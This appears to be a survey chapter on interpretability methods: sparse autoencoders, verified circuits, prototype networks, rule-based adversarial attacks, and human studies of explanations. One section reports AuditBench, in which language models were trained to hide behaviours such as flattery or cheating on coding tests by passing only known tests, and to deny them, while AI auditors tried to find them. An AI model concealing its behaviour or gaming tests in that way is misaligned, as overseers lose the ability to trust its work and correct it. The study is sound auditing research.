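In language models, the usual tool for discovery is the sparse autoencoder. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a common hypothesis about why: the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. In its basic form it turns the activations h at one place in the model into a longer list z, and then rebuilds h from z:

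z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz

Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and each entry of z says how strongly the corresponding feature is active. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term rewards accurate copies. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active for any one input.

For example, let h be (1.2, 1.6), and let D contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild h exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third can rebuild it exactly on its own with a strength of 2. The two options differ only in their penalty, so training pushes the model toward the third feature, which has the smaller total strength.

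#### The labels come afterwards

At this point a feature is identified only by its number in a list. To name it, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common, or ask another language model to do so. A verifier could check a rule about feature 812 as easily as a rule about stop signs, because the feature and a stop-sign detector are both functions of the input. But if the requirement is about stop signs, someone has to test on labelled examples whether feature 812 detects them, just as they would test a detector trained by a user.

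A label that sounds right is weak evidence. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a 2026 result by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automatic scoring rated the labels about as highly as those for trained models, although a random model has learned nothing.

#### Features that depend on the training run

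The people who train the autoencoder choose the layer, the texts, the number of features and λ. Even with all of these fixed, two runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. This is a problem for an audit, because its purpose may be to find the rare ones.

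Changing the number of features changes what they represent. With more features, a feature for the word "bank" may split usefully into one for investment banks and one for river banks. It may also split into features for particular words and spellings, which usually isn't helpful.

A more serious problem is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one already represents part of what it should. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may fail to activate on "short" if there is a separate feature for that word. This happens because using one feature instead of two can reduce the penalty. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0), "short" is (0, 1), and the word "short" produces the activations (1, 1). Using both features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the feature for "short" turns to point along (1,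 1), it can represent the word alone with a penalty of about 1.4. The feature for S then looks sensible on all the examples that activate it, so somebody who checks only those will not see the words it misses.

### Certifying a replacement network

The features of a sparse autoencoder belong to a second network that only approximates the model, though people often read them as the model's own. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to determine how far the two can differ. They also study transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of copying its input, it imitates one of the model's multi-layer perceptrons, which transform each token separately.

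Let g be the part of the model that the replacement r imitates (for a sparse autoencoder, g simply returns its input). For a set H of activations, r is δ-equivalent to g if

for every h in H: every coordinate of g(h) − r(h) lies between −δ and δ

Suppose g(h) is ReLU(h) and r(h) is 0.9 × ReLU(h). For inputs from −1 to 2, the difference is at most 0.2, so r is 0.2-equivalent to g. For inputs up to 10, δ has to be at least 1, so, as with local robustness, a value of δ means little without the set of inputs it applies to.

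To check the criterion, Ladner and Althoff run g and r side by side, subtract one output from the other and use the verifier to bound the difference. They query the verifier repeatedly to find the smallest δ it can prove, and search for bad inputs to get a lower bound on δ. The set H is a region around the activations produced by a sentence and by rewordings of it.

For GPT-2, an early and small language model, they proved a δ below 1 for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1. That isn't negligible, since rewording a sentence changes the model's own activations by about as much. Results were worse at later layers and for transcoders, which have a harder task. The verifier's conservative bounds can't be the main reason for the trend over the layers, because the errors found by the search also grew.

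#### How many features survive a rewording

A person reading the features wants them to stay much the same when a sentence's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after rewordings of varying strength. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. If two lists of 20 share ten features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows the average over all layers.

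| Model | Replacement | Overlap, slight rewording | Overlap, heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
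| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means that only four or five of the 20 features remain. The overlap could be even lower for a rewording that nobody tried. Neither type of replacement was consistently better. Transcoders kept more features than sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 but fewer in Gemma 2.

#### Training with the verifier in mind

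Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that penalises the whole range of possible errors over a region, not just the errors on single examples. This lowered the provable δ by about 90 per cent. The retrained autoencoder also activated 81 per cent fewer features per input (13.9 on average), which makes it easier to interpret.

The features hardly became more stable. The verifier could guarantee that two or three of the 20 most active features for a sentence would stay in the top 20. This instability may come from GPT-2 rather than its replacement. Even a slight rewording changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases, and an accurate replacement should be just as sensitive. Stable features also wouldn't be enough to show that a replacement is good, since one that always showed the same 20 features would have a perfect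 overlap but be useless.

The guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time. To cover the whole model, the region proved for each layer would have to contain everything the previous layer can output, and the current regions are too small for that (by a factor of about five at layer 6). A small δ also doesn't guarantee that the features represent every dangerous property.

### Circuits that need no names

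A circuit is a part of the network, such as a few dozen neurons or filters, that is responsible for some behavior. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits in the original network, so they don't have to show that a replacement is faithful to it. They also don't label the components. They prove that the circuit C gives nearly the same output as the full network f, in two senses.

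Input robustness means that the two agree on a whole region Z of inputs while every component outside the circuit stays at a constant value, such as zero:

for every x in Z: |C(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Patching robustness deals with an objection to that constant, which may be a value that the components never take in practice. It requires agreement on given inputs xⱼ for all the values a that the outside components can take when the network processes any input in Z:

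for every xⱼ and every such a: |C(xⱼ, a) − f(xⱼ)| ≤ δ

In both cases the verifier receives one large network made of f and a copy of the circuit. The usual way to find circuits compares C and f on sampled inputs only. Hadad and colleagues checked how many of the circuits found in that way are robust over the whole input region:

| Pictures | Robust, sampled search | Robust, verified search | Average size, sampled / verified | Time, verified search |
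|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway pictures (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 180 s |

So the sampled circuits were missing only a few components, but without them, most of the circuits were unreliable. However, the sampled search took less than a second, and the verified search worked only on small image networks of the type used in verification competitions.

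#### When is a circuit as small as it can be?

People usually prefer small circuits, but "small" has several meanings. Suppose a network has one component that outputs b and two that output a, where a and b are each 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of the components output 1. The two copies of a cancel out, so the network's output always equals b, and the component that outputs b is enough on its own. But removing any one component makes the output wrong for some inputs, so a procedure that removes one component at a time keeps all three. The same could happen with concepts.

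The remedy is again monotonicity, which requires that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Canizales and colleagues had to assume this for concepts, but Hadad and colleagues prove it for circuits that have both types of robustness, provided that the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of allowed component values is also allowed. A single pass of deletion then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking faithfulness. The hitting-set rule also applies to circuits, so a smallest circuit is a smallest set that shares a component with every "blocking set", a group of components whose removal breaks faithfulness.

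These proofs relate part of a network to the whole network. An engineer can learn from one that 30 filters are enough to reproduce the traffic sign network's behavior on inputs close to certain pictures, but not whether any of them responds to octagons.

### Proofs over learned prototypes

Another option is to build the network so that its concepts come with pictures. A prototype network compares patches of an input with prototypes, which are stored patches from the training pictures, and computes the class scores from the similarities. It usually explains a decision by showing the most similar prototypes. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that such explanations often don't guarantee the decision, and extends abductive explanations from pixels to prototype networks.

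Their example has two classes of penguin and five prototypes. Each prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch of the picture.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

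The scores are 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network outputs "royal". The usual explanation would be the royal's beak, the prototype with the highest activation. But another picture could have activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal's beak would still have the highest activation, 8, but the network would output "emperor", with a score of 137 against 115 for "royal".

An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the picture's embedding that rules out such cases:

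for every picture x: if the facts in E hold for x, then f(x) is the same class

The simplest way to find such an explanation is to add prototypes from highest activation to lowest until the class is certain. With only the royal's beak listed, every other activation could be anything from 0 to 8, which isn't enough to guarantee the class. Adding the emperor's neck patch, at 3, limits the three remaining activations to at most 3. In the worst case, "emperor" then gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and "royal" gets 80 + 15 = 95, so the prediction is guaranteed. The explanation includes a prototype that is evidence for the other class because its low activation limits the rest.

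#### Distances instead of a solver

The researchers also use a finer method based on the distances between patches and prototypes. Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from the prototype of the royal's beak, which is at distance 5 from the prototype of the emperor's beak. By the triangle inequality, the patch is between 4 and 6 away from the emperor's beak, so the patch can't closely resemble it. Knowing the patch's distance from a second prototype narrows its position further, to the intersection of two spheres.

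Limits on the distances give limits on the similarities, which in turn give limits on the activations. Because the final layer is linear, the worst case for each rival class can be computed as a sum, with the upper limit for each prototype that counts more towards the rival and the lower limit for each that counts more towards the predicted class. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the explanation is valid. This check doesn't require a verifier. It also doesn't require choosing a radius ε, because the guarantee covers every picture that fits the facts.

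#### The size of the explanations

The table shows how many prototypes the simple method needed on average.

| Pictures | When the network was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9 | no errors in the sample |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 12 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford Pet) | 68 | 123 |
| Flowers (Oxford Flowers) | 194 | 526 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 217 | 352 |

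A list of the ten most similar prototypes is therefore rarely enough, except for digits. With the triangle inequality, explaining a correct decision about a bird took 671 patch-prototype pairs on average, and explaining a wrong one took all 98,000. Soria and colleagues (2025) conclude that explanations of this size are arguably not readable, and that the finding weakens the claim that prototype networks are interpretable by design. They also suggest that a very long explanation could signal that the prediction is wrong.

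Much depends on the type of network. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, adapt the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways, for instance by angle. For the same collection of birds, the simple method gave these averages:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
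| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net does best partly because training pushes most of its final weights to zero and allows no negative ones. Its similarities for each patch also add up to 1, so a patch with a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype has at most 0.1 left for all the others. On the cat and dog images, a method that uses the zero weights needed 30 prototypes and less than a tenth of a second. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, the finer methods that work with distances ran out of time on the bird images.

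A person can look through eighteen patches but must again decide what they show. Names such as "royal's beak" are in the penguin example only to help the reader, and the network neither receives nor produces them. It may treat two patches as similar for a reason a person wouldn't guess, such as a shared background.

### Detecting a property that somebody can already name

To check whether a language model's activations represent a particular property, such as whether the model should refuse a request, an engineer can look for a sparse autoencoder feature with a suitable label. Alternatively, they can collect labelled examples and train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations.

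Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes when the concept is known in advance. They write that sparse autoencoders are designed to discover which features exist, not to test whether a particular one does. This difference comes from the training objectives. Training penalises a probe for every labelled example it gets wrong. It penalises a sparse autoencoder for reconstructing its input poorly and for too much feature activity, but doesn't reward a feature for covering every case of a concept.

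To detect absorption, researchers look for inputs on which a probe for the concept responds strongly but the feature doesn't, while another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe. They therefore judge the feature against the probe. In the bound on unsafe braking, the words that the feature misses would count towards the second term, which covers cases where the property is present but the detector doesn't respond. Improving how accurately and sparsely autoencoders copy activations doesn't automatically solve this, since such improvements don't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

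Probes share the weaknesses of all user-supplied concepts, including that they can't find what nobody has thought of. If a language model judges loan applications by the applicant's writing style, no probe for income or age will reveal it, but a sparse autoencoder might produce a feature that prompts someone to investigate. It therefore makes sense to use the autoencoder to find a concept, then collect examples of it and train a probe to detect it. Barez and colleagues also advise testing a feature by intervening on it, to check that removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, that activating it alone produces the concept, and that it has no other effects.

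### Hybrid vocabularies

Some researchers combine the two sources of concepts in one model. In Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, part of the autoencoder's list is reserved for concepts that the user names, and the rest is free. The training for an image network has three stages:

1. For each named concept, such as "beard", train a unit to output whether the concept is present and where in the picture it is.
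2. Freeze these units and train a decoder to rebuild the network's activations from them as well as it can.
3. Train free units, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, to supply whatever is still missing.

The order matters because the free units only get what the named ones leave over. People don't have to label the pictures either, because a vision-language model detects whether the concept is present and a segmentation model marks its position. The user supplies only a word, but its meaning now depends on two other networks and their mistakes.

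Ding and colleagues tested whether the named units describe only their subject. They rebuilt the activations from facial concepts alone and divided the error for the background by the error for the face. A high ratio means that the units describe the face and not the background. In three layers of a ResNet-18, the ratio was between 1.40 and 1.47, compared with about 1.0 for an earlier method that represents concepts as vectors. The comparison favours the hybrid because it was trained on the position of each concept, while the earlier method was trained only on whether the concept was present.

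The researchers trained 36 free units, few enough to inspect by hand, and went back to looking at the pictures that activated each one most. If the network relied on a watermark that the user hadn't named, the watermark would have to show up in these units.

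## How do the two approaches compare when tested on the same task?

Researchers can add a watermark to the training pictures to test whether a method would expose it. Few such experiments include both methods that use named concepts and methods that look only at inputs or outputs. Most of those that do are about finding faults, either by searching for inputs on which a network misbehaves or by showing explanations to people.

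### Attacking a rule instead of an output

An ordinary adversarial attack searches for a small change to a picture that alters the network's output. Dankworth and colleagues compare it with an attack on a rule about concepts, such as "red and octagonal, therefore stop sign".

The usual attacks work by lowering a number in small steps, but a rule is either true or false. The researchers therefore use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. For pictures, "and" is the smaller of two values and "not a" is 1 − a. A common definition of "a implies b" is then the larger of 1 − a and b.

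Suppose the detectors output 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "octagonal", and the network outputs 0.95 for "stop sign". The left side of the rule has the value 0.8, so the whole rule has the value 0.95, the larger of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 0.95. If a change to the picture lowers "stop sign" to 0.1, the rule drops to 0.2. But if the same change also lowers "octagonal" to 0.1, the rule goes back up to 0.9, because it doesn't restrict the network's output on pictures without an octagon. A successful attack therefore has to change the network's output while keeping both detector outputs high.

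This is also the reason for the paper's theorem about the search space. Write α for the concepts on the left and l for the class on the right. A picture breaks the rule only if α holds and l doesn't, so

{x : α and not l} ⊆ {x : not l}

Every picture that breaks the rule would also count as a success for an ordinary attack, but not the other way round. The theorem doesn't imply that the remaining pictures are easier to find. Dankworth and colleagues suggest that the restriction may steer the search towards more meaningful changes. In an earlier position paper, they predicted that such pictures would be particularly efficient for retraining.

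The rule "not octagonal, therefore not a stop sign" can reveal a fault that an ordinary attack misses. The network may still correctly output "stop sign" for an altered picture of one, although the octagon detector no longer fires. This breaks the rule, but an attack that tries to change the output would have failed. The fault may be in the detector, however, and not in the network.

#### Robustness after retraining

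The researchers retrained five kinds of image network on equal numbers of original and attacked pictures. The ordinary attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes a picture in small steps towards a wrong output while staying within a fixed distance of the original. The rule attack used the same procedure on the rules. As a control, they also retrained networks on pictures changed to fit the rules better.

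The table shows F1 scores for traffic signs that PGD had altered.

| Network | Not retrained | Output attack | Rule attack | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |

Retraining on output attacks worked best for all five networks, but the test favoured this method because it used the same kind of attack. Retraining on rule attacks also helped a great deal, but so did the control, which pushed the pictures in the opposite direction. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from training on altered pictures of any kind.

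#### Removing a learned bias

For the other test, the researchers pasted a coloured rectangle of 5 by 5 pixels into each traffic sign picture, with a different colour for each class. A network could then learn the colours and ignore the signs. These are the F1 scores on the original pictures:

| Network | Not retrained | Output attack | Rule attack | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
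| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Dankworth and colleagues conclude that rule attacks are better at removing bias, but these attacks lead on three networks by at most 0.02, and the ordinary attack achieves nearly all of the recovery without using concepts. On traffic signs without rectangles, the lead was also 0.02 for ResNet-8 and 0.007 for the transformer, so only part of this small advantage can be due to the bias. A less obvious bias than a coloured rectangle might separate the methods more clearly, but the researchers leave that question open.

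The results also depend on how accurate the detectors are. To keep a detector for one property from relying on another, they were trained partly on 7,227 artificial signs with every combination of shape, colour and symbol, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs. The detectors for shape and colour were almost perfect, but the rule for stop signs also includes the word "STOP", and the detector for that word had an F1 score of only 0.196 in the transformer, compared with 0.904 in VGG-16. Some attacks on the stop sign rule may therefore have had little to do with the lettering.

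#### A model that reads code

The same paper tests a small language model that decides whether a function written in C has a security flaw. Under the rule, a function is vulnerable if it performs an unsafe memory operation and has at least one of four other problems, such as a missing bounds check. The five concept detectors were fairly good, ranking a function with the concept above one without it in 92 to 95 per cent of cases.

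Here an attack rewrites the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function or adding a comment. On average, 27,032 rewritten functions per run changed the model's output, but only 2,536 changed whether the rule held. The researchers used equal numbers of each for retraining.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 64.9% | 0.569 |
| Retrained on output attacks | 58.9% | 0.423 |
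| Retrained on rule attacks | 65.0% | 0.587 |

The rule attacks avoided the damage that the output attacks did, but the improvement over the original model is smaller than the variation between runs. The scores also come from ordinary test functions, so they don't show whether the retrained model resists rewritten code or has lost a bias.

### Planted cues

In the rectangle experiment, the researchers knew the bias and could retrain the network, but an auditor may have only the finished network and not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of explanation in both situations: four heat-map methods, TCAV, and a method that lists the training examples with the most influence on an output.

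The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in the pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as faulty if it then moved more than 85 per cent of those pictures to the cue's class. To count as sound, a network had to move fewer than 10 per cent for every cue and class.

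#### When the tester suspects the cue

A tester who suspects that a network uses the hospital tag can look at heat maps for pictures that contain it. On hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. The maps for a sound network that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a heat map that highlights the tag is weak evidence that the network uses it.

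When the cue itself was used as the concept, TCAV distinguished the faulty network from the sound one for tags and stripes, and was less prone to false alarms than heat maps. Neither approach was reliable for the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

#### When nobody suspects it

A tester who doesn't think of the tag will test only medical concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the TCAV scores for those concepts did not differ significantly between the sound network and the one they had confirmed was faulty. This is another example of the missing concept problem.

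Heat maps don't require a list of concepts, but they can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. For hand X-rays without the tag, the maps of the faulty and the sound network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with the fourth. The lower values mean that the maps did differ, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a tester wouldn't detect the fault from them. A tester rarely has a sound copy of the network to compare against, and a difference between the maps wouldn't show that a tag caused it.

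The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Only one of the two groups knew about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound, not informed | Faulty, not informed | Sound, informed | Faulty, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
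| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Without the warning, heat maps and TCAV's concept scores did equally well, and both left people undecided about the classifier.

### Later tests with hidden faults

These results are from 2022 and concern methods that were already a few years old. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues and concluded, more hopefully, that some explanations may work.

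*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut in 0 to 100 per cent of the training pictures, in steps of ten, and tests whether the importance of the real concepts changes as models rely more on the shortcut. The correlation was 0.85 for photographs of faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. So a shortcut can affect the scores of other concepts even if nobody has named the shortcut. But the correlation comes from comparing 11 models, and an auditor with only one model can't make that comparison.

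*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses discovered concepts instead, and needs no labels for the bias. One of its tests uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Suppressing the suspicious concepts substantially improved accuracy on the group of pictures with the lowest accuracy, both in Waterbirds and in a collection of faces. This test is closer to the auditor's situation, because the method itself suggests which concepts to suspect.

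#### Language models with secret habits

The largest recent comparison concerns language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. Another AI model, acting as the auditor, could chat with the model under test and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

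Some tools used only the model's text. Others used its activations, including a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with chat alone. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The sparse autoencoder gave little benefit for any type of model.

The sparse autoencoder helped in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of government gave it ideas for what to ask. With each of two text-based tools, it succeeded in 15.

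Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behavior. An auditor still has to turn such a clue into a hypothesis, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that coming up with the right hypothesis is hard, while checking it against the evidence is easy.

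This comparison covers only discovered concepts and a model's outputs, so it doesn't test heat maps over tokens or concepts that a user defined in advance. Activation-based tools helped most with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and on average slightly hurt results for the models with the stronger training against confessing. Habits that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find than any of the habits tested here.

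### What people conclude from explanations

The auditor in that experiment was a program, but explanations are usually for people, who can misread them. In the study with printed captions, described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, people who read heat maps were right only 52 per cent of the time. The researchers first removed the captions from the test pictures. If a network still classified the pictures well, it must have been using the object. People then rated, from the heat maps, how important the object and the caption were to the network.

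In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no clear difference or chose the wrong answer. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study used two heat-map methods, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other didn't.

TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on, but this part of the comparison was done by computer, without human participants. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people answered almost perfectly when given concept scores, but the original description of the experiment mentions no group that received them. The experiment is therefore good evidence against heat maps, but weaker evidence that people do better with concepts.

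#### Concepts as sets of pictures

People can misread concepts too. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people photographs of somebody near a railway track, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" from a simulated AI system. The system explained each verdict with a heat map and a "concept", a set of five other pictures that it supposedly classed as similar. People then rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

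If the photograph showed a man walking on the tracks, the five pictures could match it in different ways:

| Type of concept | The five pictures show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalised | people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | people walking in various places | 39.9 |
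| Irrelevant | people in similar clothes | 31.9 |

People rated the system that generalises over actions lower than the precise one, and no differently from a system that consistently mistook walking for standing. Müller had expected them to rate it as highly as the precise one. Generalising over actions arguably reflects the danger better, since anybody on the tracks is at risk. People did notice when a person's position relative to the tracks was wrong, and position matters most for safety.

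Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, followed this up with a study of 59 people, using a feature that should not matter, the background. If all five pictures have the same background as the photograph, the system may be relying on it, so people should rate that system lower. But the average rating was 55.0 with the same background and 53.6 with varied ones, which is not a significant difference. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same one and 40 had no real preference.

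The instructions had warned participants that pictures could be too similar, and the identical backgrounds were easy to see. When the pictures showed different distances to the tracks, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Müller and Klausing suspect that people answer an easier question than the one they are asked. Participants may judge whether a feature matters for danger instead of whether the system uses it, and so ignore the background because it is irrelevant to danger.

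The concepts in both studies had no names. A caption such as "person on tracks" might help people recognise a generalisation, but it might also hide the problem with the background, since people reading it would not see the repeated scenery.

Neither study compares concepts with heat maps, because every participant in the first saw both and no participant in the second saw a heat map. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby et al., 2025) comes closer. In its design, some groups get no explanation, some get concepts, and some get concepts with saliency maps. No group gets saliency maps alone, so the design can show what the maps add to concepts but not which of the two works better.

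#### Explanations that a person can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people check the answer, which gives another way to compare the approaches for individual decisions. They liken a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science. For example, finding out whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match can take extremely long, but checking a proposed colouring takes only one look at each link.

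Whether an explanation lets a reader check an AI system's answer depends more on the task than on the form of the explanation. Suppose the system explains its answers using only the input, by highlighting a few words of a text. If the task is to find a fact in a trusted source, the reader can check the answer by reading the highlighted words. If the task is to judge whether a review is positive, the highlighted words show what influenced the system, but the reader still has to judge the review.

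Concepts can pass the test when they are easier to see than the answer and the rule that links them to it is sound. A driver can check "red" and "octagonal" at a glance. A doctor might be able to check "bone spur" on an X-ray, but a patient can't. The limit of about 32 concepts that people accept suggests that long lists lose this advantage. This reasoning extends the argument beyond the 29 results that Fok and Weld collected, none of which came from tests of named concepts.

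### Where no comparison exists

Nobody appears to have formally proved properties of one network both in pixels and in concepts, then counted the faults that each approach found. Xie and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both worked with German traffic signs, but they used different networks, picture sizes and properties, so their success rates and running times can't be compared. The experiments with planted cues tested heat maps and concept scores, not abductive explanations, so it is unknown whether a proof that a corner of the picture guarantees the output would lead people to a hidden watermark more often than a heat map does.

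The table below therefore combines results from separate studies. The last column covers concepts that researchers find inside the model. These concepts can suggest what to test, but trained probes are more reliable for detecting a property that someone can already name.

| | Input-only explanations | User-supplied concepts | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | The allowed changes and what counts as one feature | Names, examples or descriptions, and a detector | Data and settings for the search, then labels |
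| What a specification can mention | Pixels, tokens or measured quantities | Any property that has a detector | Numbered features, or named properties once somebody has matched them |
| What a proof can guarantee | The output for every input in a stated region | That the network obeys a rule, as the detectors define its terms | That a circuit or replacement stays close to the model, or that certain prototypes fix the class |
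| How it can fail unnoticed | A reader sees a meaning in the patch that the network doesn't use | The detector misses cases, or the vocabulary lacks the real cause | A feature misses cases that its label covers, or the search never finds the real cause |
| Main cost | Computing time, from seconds to hours per picture | Collecting examples and testing the detectors | Training, interpreting the features and testing their labels |
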